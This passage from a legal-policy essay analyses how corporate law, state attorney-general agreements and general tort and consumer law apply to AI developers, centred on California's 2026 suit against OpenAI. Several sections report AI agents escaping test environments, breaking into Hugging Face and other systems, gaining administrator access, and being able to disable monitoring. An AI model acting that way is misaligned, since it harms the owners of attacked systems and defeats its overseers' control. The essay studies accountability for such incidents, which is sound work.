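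Buying shares in a listed company would not help an outsider much either. In 1969 Charles Pillsbury learned that Honeywell, a Delaware corporation based in Minnesota, was making fragmentation bombs for the Vietnam War. He bought shares and asked for its records on weapons production, hoping to persuade the company to stop. The Minnesota Supreme Court denied his request in 1971 because he was concerned about the war, not the value of his investment. A hospital director who bought shares in a developer after an attack would face the same objection to her purpose. She also could not bring a derivative claim over the release, because Delaware requires the shareholder to have owned shares at the time of the wrong.

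## Public benefit corporations and the people they affect

Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider people who own no shares in it, but in Delaware only shareholders can sue if the directors neglect this duty. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and xAI was once a Nevada one.

### The Delaware statute

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation on August 1, 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of an H2O open casebook. Ordinary corporate law still applies to these companies, except where the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter adds to or changes it.

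A public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. The benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders. An AI developer could name the advancement of medicine or music as its benefit without mentioning safety.

Directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. The statute does not set their relative weights. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and free of conflicts of interest, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

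The board in the earlier example read about its new model's weak filters, discussed them for an hour and approved the release. If the company had been a public benefit corporation, the directors would have had to consider the patients at the Albany hospital. They could still have decided that the revenue and the benefits to customers outweighed the danger. A court would probably have accepted that decision unless the release broke some other law.

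A public benefit corporation must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the company's success. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require this. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* therefore wrongly describes a yearly public report as a requirement of this corporate form, though OpenAI has separately agreed to publish one.

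Shareholders can sue over a failure to balance interests only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million of stock, whichever is less. OpenAI was unlisted when it restructured in October 2025. Its controlling nonprofit received about 26 percent, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). At that valuation, 2 percent was worth about $10 billion. Microsoft could have sued alone, since it held roughly 27 percent, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The threshold does not apply to claims that directors neglected their oversight duty.

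Even a shareholder who won might get only a court order, and no money from the directors. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for failures that were not disloyal or in bad faith. A failure to balance interests does not count as disloyal or in bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate provides otherwise.

The hospital's patients could not get even that, because the statute expressly provides that directors owe no duty to a person just because the company's conduct affects her or because she would gain from the stated benefit. The directors must consider her, but in Hohfeld's terms she holds no right against them.

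### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, share a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. A scholar of nonprofit accountability noted in Business Standard that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission in its tax filing for 2024. Delaware's attorney general still describes the mission as including the technology's safe development.

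OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). A listing would let a shareholder with $2 million of stock bring a claim that currently requires a stake worth billions.

Anthropic's stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes Anthropic as publicly traded, in which case the $2 million threshold already applies to it. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. But Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

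Elon Musk's xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024. The public learned of the change more than a year later, when CNBC reported it. The company's Grok models now belong to SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Dropping the status is easy in Delaware too, where it takes the same board and shareholder votes as most other changes to a company's certificate of incorporation, and the people the company affects have no vote.

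### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, which gave two state attorneys general unusual influence over its restructuring. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that hold assets in his state. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After both officials intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, and each official set terms for not objecting to the revised plan.

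The most important term replaces the duty to balance for one class of decisions. On "safety and security issues", OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, or any other interest. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records this and the other main terms:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Kind of duty |
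|---|---|---|
| Directors' reasons | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | Limits what directors may consider, but sets no level of risk |
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board can require mitigations or halt a release | Closest to self-set, because the committee decides how much risk is acceptable |
| Risks to teenagers and others | OpenAI will continue to take measures to reduce them | Substantive in aim, but with no minimum |
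| Control | The nonprofit appoints and removes OpenAI Group's directors | Procedural |
| Public report | OpenAI Group reports on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | Procedural |
| State oversight | Regular meetings with the attorney general, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain major changes | Procedural |

None of these terms sets a level of safety that OpenAI must reach. The rule about directors' reasons comes closest to a substantive duty, because it removes the most obvious motive for accepting too much risk. But a director could sincerely believe that releasing a dangerous model serves humanity. OpenAI has argued that broad release is one of the better ways to make AI safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director could also justify considering revenue by arguing that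 the mission needs money.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds allow it. This goes further than SB 53, under which a developer may release any model that its framework permits. However, the committee has no duty to use this power, and it belongs to the same organisation as the company it supervises.

Attorney General Bonta can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, but it can rewrite its safety framework on its own. The nonprofit's board could still give up the special shares through which it controls OpenAI Group. It would have to notify the attorney general before consenting to a change of control. The memorandum gives him no veto, but the notice would give him time to go to court.

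Members of the public cannot enforce the terms, although the memorandum recognises that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to its "public beneficiaries". Jennings's role resembles that of Christopher Stone's guardian, except that she answers only to Delaware voters while representing people in places such as Jakarta, and perhaps people not yet born.

### The terms in use

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for information had also held up releases "many other times" and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony as an encouraging sign but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee acted. The testimony is good evidence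 that the committee can slow OpenAI down, but it does not show whether the committee would stop a release that mattered a great deal to the business.

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI also met this deadline when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined on September 9, 2026. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

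In its account of the break-in at Hugging Face, Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The coalition argues that the attorneys general had sought commitments about this kind of decision.

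That is probably right about the purpose of the terms, but their wording is narrower. The rule about reasons binds OpenAI Group's board and the safety committee, and the decision to continue a test may never have reached either. Not For Private Gain does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has not disclosed how it defines "safety and security" decisions, and the coalition found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff.

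The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers to compliance with California's laws but does not mention the 2025 memorandum. Delaware's Department of Justice also served a subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Bonta's November lawsuit named the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants, but IBTimes UK's list of the claims does not include a breach of the memorandum. As of early December, neither attorney general appears to have asked a court to enforce the 2025 terms.

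The difficulty of proof may be one reason. To show that OpenAI broke the rule about reasons, Bonta would need evidence of why its directors acted as they did, and few directors would write down that they had put profit before safety. The memorandum's terms on meetings and information may help him more, because they let him question the company before anything goes wrong.

### Benefit reports

Most other states with benefit corporations require more reporting than Delaware does. They generally follow a model law that requires the company to publish a yearly report on its website, assessing its performance against a standard developed by an outside organisation.

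For *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for the required reports of roughly a hundred early benefit corporations and found that only about 8 percent had produced one. Many of these companies were small and new, and some of their owners may not have known about the requirement. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a large developer with a legal department would do, but it does show that a reporting duty achieves little when nobody checks compliance. Maxime Verheyden also found poor compliance in *Public Reporting by Benefit Corporations* (2018).

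Murray's count would be hard to repeat in Delaware, because companies there are allowed to send their statements only to shareholders. An outsider cannot tell whether a company kept its statement private or never wrote one.

Anthropic does more than Delaware requires by making its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) public and promising a new one every year. The report assesses progress under five headings, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and closes with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These comments may add some independence, but Anthropic chose the headings and made the assessment, so the report has the same weakness as the risk summaries that developers publish under SB 53.

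OpenAI's first yearly report under the memorandum was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain the safety committee's part in the events before the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum only requires the reports to demonstrate progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could probably leave this explanation out.

### The British duty

Under section 172 of Britain's Companies Act 2006, a director of any company must act in the way she believes in good faith will best promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, she must "have regard to" employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. These interests rank lower than in a Delaware public benefit corporation, because directors consider them when deciding how to benefit shareholders.

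Since 2019, large British companies have also had to publish a yearly statement on how their directors met this duty. The statements are public, unlike Delaware's, but the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees company reporting, has criticised many as too generic to show how stakeholders affected any decision.

Britain has no 2 percent threshold, but a shareholder needs a court's permission to pursue the company's claim against its directors. In 2023, the environmental group ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares in Shell, sought permission to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. The High Court refused, partly because it was up to the directors to decide how to weigh the many considerations facing the company. A community harmed by a company's conduct has no claim under section 172.

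### Protection for cautious directors

Defenders of public benefit corporations argue that the form protects directors who put safety before profit. Ordinary Delaware law can punish directors who openly put another goal before profit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the directors of craigslist had adopted a takeover defence, partly to preserve the site's community-minded culture. The Court of Chancery struck it down because the directors of a for-profit company could not pursue that aim at the expense of shareholder value.

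The legal protection that directors of a public benefit corporation have matters most when someone wants to buy the company. An ordinary board that has decided to sell control must usually seek the best price, but these directors could turn down the highest bidder if they thought it would be careless with dangerous models.

The public benefit corporation form adds much less when directors only want to delay a release. An ordinary corporation's board can already justify a delay as a way to avoid lawsuits and protect the company's reputation, and a court would rarely second-guess that decision.

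Legal protection may also be too weak to withstand commercial pressure. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no duty to maximise profit when it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and that Altman returned within days. The board had accused him of not being "consistently candid", so the dispute was not simply between safety and profit. But it shows that staff and investors can defeat a board even when the law protects it. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. That duty would be procedural, but it would ensure that boards at least hear about safety.

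Critics reply that the duty to balance constrains nobody, because the people with the most at stake cannot enforce it. The statute's wording gives them a strong case. The lenient test that protects a director who delays a profitable model also protects one who releases a dangerous model, as long as she is informed and has no conflict of interest. Leo Strine, the judge in the Massey Energy case, saw promise in public benefit corporations but stressed in *Making It Easier for Directors to "Do the Right Thing"?* (2014) that they still leave power with shareholders, who elect the board and are the only ones who can sue.

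The terms imposed on OpenAI also support the critics. If the duty to balance had been enough to protect the public, the attorneys general would have had little reason to replace it for safety decisions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal and identified the replacement of that duty as the most important change. The attorneys general could demand it because OpenAI had begun as a charity. Anthropic did not, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to impose terms on it. The Delaware statute allows Anthropic's directors to weigh shareholders' financial interests in every safety decision, and anyone other than a shareholder who thinks they gave those interests too much weight would need a claim under some other law.

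## General law when the safety statute does not apply

People harmed by an AI developer may have a claim against it even if no AI statute covers them. Three older bodies of law matter most in California. Negligence law requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to injure others, and to pay for the harm they cause if they don't. Public nuisance law prohibits unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, and the state can ask a court to stop it. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

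These duties are substantive, because a court rather than the developer decides how much risk is too much. They also have no list of covered harms and no threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. A chatbot's conversations with a gunman, for example, would probably fall outside SB 53, which covers help with weapons only if they are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Yet OpenAI faces more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

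### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, on behalf of the people of California. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may name later. The suit was the first by a state over that year's AI cyberattacks, but Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida's suit makes ten claims, including negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. California's makes only two, public nuisance and unfair competition.

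The California Attorney General alleges in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, but deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing them. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state also claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. No court has yet ruled on any of the state's allegations.

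The complaint alleges that in other incidents, agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI and attacked or entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, including by using monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. An order to secure its tests would impose a substantive duty on OpenAI that SB 53 does not contain, though it would not bind other developers.

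OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out over an industry-wide problem, and it also defended its response to the attack. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He said the company had also worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

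Neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53, and the California Attorney General's release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), does not mention the act. In September, Bonta had named both SB 53 and consumer-protection law as ways to hold frontier developers to account. The act could still matter to the unfair-competition claim, since a practice that violates another statute can be "unlawful" under unfair-competition law. Neither the release nor press accounts of the complaint report that the state has used SB 53 this way.

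Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. His office announced on October 1 that it had served the subpoena "yesterday". The Los Angeles Times also gives September, but IBTimes UK gives October. The complaint refers to "subpoenas", so there may have been more than one.

The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta defended the suit in a newsletter on November 22. It reported no new filing.

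### Finding the public right

To win on public nuisance, the state must prove that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. The first difficulty is that Hugging Face's servers are private property. Breaking into them is ordinarily a private wrong to Hugging Face, and 80 such break-ins might still be only private wrongs. Reuters reports that the state accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services. The state also claims in its complaint that a future escape could endanger almost anything that relies on a computer system or an internet connection.

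California precedent somewhat helps the state. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a public nuisance finding against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The court rejected the companies' argument that paint on the walls of private houses did not affect a public right, describing housing as an essential community resource like water or electricity. A judge could describe the internet in much the same way.

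Courts elsewhere have been more cautious about applying public nuisance law. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's public nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful product. This reasoning would help OpenAI less in California, because the state is suing over tests OpenAI ran itself, not over what customers did with a product.

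The court would then have to weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct. OpenAI can argue that testing a model's hacking ability is valuable because it reveals dangers before release. According to IBTimes UK, the state compares the harm with the value of *unsafe* testing. That argument is much easier to win. If OpenAI could have learned as much in a better-sealed environment, the weak containment had little social value beyond saving time and money.

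Causation is relatively simple to prove in this case because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack. It would be harder to prove if criminals had used a released model, since they might have succeeded with a competitor's model.

The state will also need to show a continuing danger if it wants an order about future tests. OpenAI can point to the safeguards it has added since July. But according to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

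Hugging Face might be able to sue for public nuisance too. California lets a private person sue if the nuisance was "specially injurious" to her, and few others could show an injury like Hugging Face's.

### Misleading statements and unfair practices

A statement is fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

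He does have to identify a statement specific enough to be misleading. A claim that monitoring is "robust" may be too vague, but a court can check a claim of constant oversight against the evidence. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27, which suggests that someone was watching but also makes it harder for OpenAI to explain why the test continued.

OpenAI might argue that its statements on safety are part of a public debate and deserve more First Amendment protection than advertising. Nike made a similar argument about press releases and letters defending conditions at the factories that made its shoes. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court treated those statements as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to promote its products. OpenAI's descriptions of its testing seem to resemble Nike's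 statements, but its predictions about the future of AI do not.

The state also complains of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If it relies on California's computer-crime statute to show that this access was unlawful, it will have to address the requirement that the defendant acted "knowingly". OpenAI could reply that no employee knew its agents were breaking in.

An "unfair" practice need not violate any other law, so this part of the statute comes closest to a general ban on dangerous testing. It is also the least predictable, because California courts have not settled on one test of unfairness. Some courts weigh the harm to victims against the usefulness of the practice, a test that would raise much the same dispute as the nuisance claim.

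The total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. If it treated each of 80 escapes as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could instead count each misleading communication. In a 2022 case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for more than 200,000 violations of this law and a related one on false advertising.

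Private parties who have lost money or property can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only for an injunction or the return of what the business took from them, not for damages. This might give Hugging Face an indirect way to enforce SB 53. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base an unfair-competition claim on a banking statute that gave them no right to sue. OpenAI would argue that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and no court appears to have decided the point.

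### Negligence and purely economic loss

An injured person who wants compensation would more likely sue for negligence, which California did not plead. She would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm for which the law allows recovery. The developer would owe this duty to the injured person herself, so she would hold the matching right in Hohfeld's sense and could enforce it.

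The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI has called it "unprecedented". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also called it "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An unprecedented event can still be foreseeable, because courts ask whether a reasonable developer would have expected harm of this general kind. The California Attorney General says OpenAI had publicly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

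OpenAI's point that every major lab has the same problem would be relevant to whether it took reasonable care, but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found the tugs unfit for the voyage, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

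Causation is a serious obstacle when someone misuses a model. If criminals used a model with weak filters to shut down a hospital, an injured patient would have to show that the weak filters were a substantial cause of the attack. The developer could argue that the criminals would have succeeded anyway, or that they alone were to blame. The second argument would be weaker if the developer's own tests had shown that people could get around the filters in two days.

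Many other victims of a cyberattack would lose only money, and negligence law usually does not compensate them. Starting in October 2015, a gas well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, leaked for almost four months. About 15,000 people left their homes as a result, and local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court ruled against the businesses because they had suffered no injury or property damage and the court saw no clear way to limit liability for an accident's wider economic effects.

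Suppose a similar break-in took Hugging Face offline for a day. A shop that relied on one of its hosted models could lose a day's sales, and it probably could not recover them in negligence. Hugging Face would have a better claim if the agents had damaged its systems, though the cost of investigating copied files might still count as purely economic loss. SB 53 would not cover the shop's loss either, unless it were part of a disaster large enough to meet the act's definition.

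### Where the state's evidence came from

Bonta's case relies heavily on facts that OpenAI and others chose to publish:

| What the state alleges | How the fact came out | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible | Voluntary publication |
| Agents escaped and attacked other systems | OpenAI disclosed some incidents, and outside researchers discovered others | Voluntary publication and outside research |
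| Agents inside OpenAI could disable monitoring | OpenAI published the finding in October | Voluntary publication |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI told the attorney general's office | The state's questions |
| OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight | OpenAI made public statements about its safety practices | Mostly voluntary publication, though SB 53 now requires some safety documents |

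The state has not publicly said that any of these facts came from an SB 53 incident report. These reports are confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing, but California's emergency office had already said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

OpenAI disclosed much more after its first announcement. In August, it described at a security conference in Las Vegas how it had repeatedly lost control of its models, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Officials in other states also used published facts. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) relied on "public reporting" and quoted OpenAI's admission that it had run the test without its usual filters. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the same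 attack.

The figure of 80 escapes shows what officials can learn by asking. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. If the lawsuit reaches discovery, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more.

### A gap in the statute, or two laws working together

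The suit can be read as proof that procedural law left a gap. SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months, and it covers OpenAI, where the most prominent AI safety failure of the year had happened. But the act did not prohibit the company from running a dangerous test in a weak enclosure, so the attorney general turned to an 1872 nuisance provision and a general law on business practices.

Defenders of SB 53 could reply that general law works better when a developer has to publish information. A published risk assessment can show what a company knew before an accident, which helps prove that the harm was foreseeable. A safety framework can also help a jury decide what reasonable care required. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that the police department's safety rules were admissible as evidence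 of due care, though they did not settle the standard of care.

A developer's promises may also support a claim of negligent undertaking, which applies when someone takes on a protective task and does it carelessly. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a private plaintiff's complaint, includes this claim alongside negligence and product liability. The plaintiff normally must show that the careless work increased the risk or that someone relied on it, so a published promise is not enough by itself.

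Bonta's suit gives the second reading some support because it alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. But OpenAI had published a safety framework long before SB 53 required one, and the main facts about the attack came from voluntary reports. So far, the case is better evidence of a gap than of the two kinds of law working well together.

The partnership could become more important if lawsuits make developers reluctant to publish. On September 16, OpenAI issued a policy promising to favour disclosure of incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. Two months later, the state was using the company's reports against it in court. Lawyers at other developers may well advise them to publish less. A legal duty to report such incidents would leave developers less choice, but SB 53's current threshold is too high to cover most break-ins.

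### What a lawsuit cannot repair

Authorities usually enforce general law only after something has gone wrong. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. A court can order a company to stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt, but the state would first have to know about the danger and convince a judge that harm was likely.

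Litigation can produce detailed rules for future conduct. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with a coalition of attorneys general over harm to young people on its platforms. According to the California Attorney General, the terms include default daily time limits, a block on overnight use that only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor. The settlement came nearly three years after California and other states sued in October 2023. The lead paint case took much longer, from a first complaint in 2000 to a $305 million settlement in 2019.

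The prospect of paying damages may make a developer more careful, but any harm beyond what it can pay for adds no further incentive. The economist Steven Shavell called this "the judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article of that name. If a company has $100 billion and could cause $1 trillion in harm, it stands to lose only a tenth of what its victims would.

A large company can reach this limit. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion or more in liability for wildfires. It later agreed to fund a $13.5 billion trust for fire victims, half of it in PG&E shares. An AI developer might have even less to pay victims with, because much of its value depends on future sales of the models that caused the catastrophe. Insurance could cover part of the loss, but probably not the cost of a pandemic.

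## Should procedure come before substantive standards?

Supporters of SB 53 often describe it as a first stage. On this view, a state should first make developers disclose what they know and report what goes wrong, then set safety standards once officials have learned enough to write good ones. Critics answer that people also need protection while officials are learning.

### The argument for procedure first

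Most of the case for putting procedure first comes from three reports. Bommasani and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma", a term they took from an international scientific report on AI safety. If a government acts early, on limited evidence, it may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but if it waits, it may be unprepared when the danger arrives. They recommended policies that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of accidents.

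*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), which the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, applies this reasoning to SB 53. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so under the act they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Later laws can draw on that evidence. In October, the American Enterprise Institute called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

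Put together, the reasoning runs like this:

1. No one yet knows the right safety standards for frontier AI.
2. Procedural duties produce the missing evidence.
3. Lawmakers will act on that evidence.
4. Until they do, the harm will be tolerable, or other laws will cover it.
5. Standards set too early would do more damage than the delay.
6. So legislatures should impose procedural duties first and substantive standards later.

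Some of these writers would resist parts of the argument. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill and warned lawmakers about missing early chances to act. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write Carnegie's, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Dean Ball, who advised on Carnegie's, has since joined OpenAI.

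### How much is already known

Limited knowledge about AI risks is a good reason to put off deciding how much overall risk a model may carry. Bommasani and colleagues called the methods for testing models "nascent and ad hoc". Experts looking at the same evidence disagreed about whether some dangers were decades or months away. A law that capped the chance of a model helping to start a pandemic would be of little use if nobody could measure that chance.

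But a legislature can require particular precautions without deciding how much overall risk is acceptable. Bommasani and colleagues list seat belts and building codes among their examples of successful regulation. Legislators required seat belts without first agreeing on how many road deaths were acceptable. They could similarly require an AI developer to watch its agents during hacking tests and stop the test if the agents reach the internet, without waiting for several more years of risk summaries.

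Defenders of procedure can reply that even simple precautions are hard to write into rules. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026), OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a server that handled software packages. A rule requiring an isolated environment might have changed nothing, because OpenAI thought it already had one.

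The reply works well against rules that prescribe equipment. It is much weaker against a duty to stop a test when something goes wrong, because OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation nearly three weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. Uncertainty about AI risk therefore justifies delaying some standards but not others.

### Whether procedure supplies the evidence

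A safety framework mostly records what a developer intends to do. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) mainly criticizes SB 53 for yielding "disclosure of intentions" when regulators need demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. In a companion essay, Stanford Law School compares the act with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections as well as reports.

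Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, objects that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement has to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues, by contrast, write that "trust but verify" lets government bodies verify what companies claim. SB 53 falls short of that ideal because it gives no one a routine way to examine a developer's tests.

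Bommasani and colleagues had already warned, in a line ARI quotes, that "transparency alone is insufficient". They drew this warning from the history of tobacco companies.

The obvious answer is that SB 53 is weak procedure, and that a legislature can strengthen it without setting any limit on risk. It could send evaluators into every large developer, lower the threshold for reporting incidents and give officials the unredacted results. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build up its evaluators and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. I would count this as a successful defence of procedure, but

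 it also means that SB 53 as it stands is not the first stage the argument needs.

Some evidence appears only after a state sets a requirement. A developer that never has to demonstrate an emergency shutdown may not find out whether it can perform one, and the state won't find out either. The mine citations that investors reacted to existed only because inspectors had safety standards to enforce.

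### Whether lawmakers will act

SB 53 provides for learning by requiring a state agency to report every year on whether the law's key definitions need to change. ARI accepts that this could work in California, where legislators pass hundreds of substantial bills a year, but doubts that it would work in Congress, which can take years to amend a law even when most members agree that it needs to change.

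Political opposition may explain the lack of substantive standards better than missing evidence does. According to Stanford Law School's gap analysis, SB 53 lacks SB 1047's release ban and mandatory audits because the political process rejected them. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, tried substantive duties first and turned to disclosure after the veto, which does not suggest that he thought standards were premature. He has since won a seat in Congress and promised to introduce AI safety legislation there, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If companies could defeat standards in 2024, they may be able to do so again even when the evidence is better.

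American drug law shows how long the second stage can take. A federal act of 1906 dealt mainly with purity and labelling, and did not require companies to show that their medicines were safe. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and the mixture killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration could seize it only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it had none. The following year, 32 years after the first act, Congress required companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a drug.

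California has moved faster than that. Governor Newsom's administration proposed mandatory standards less than 14 months after he signed SB 53, though the proposal is not yet law.

### Harm in the meantime

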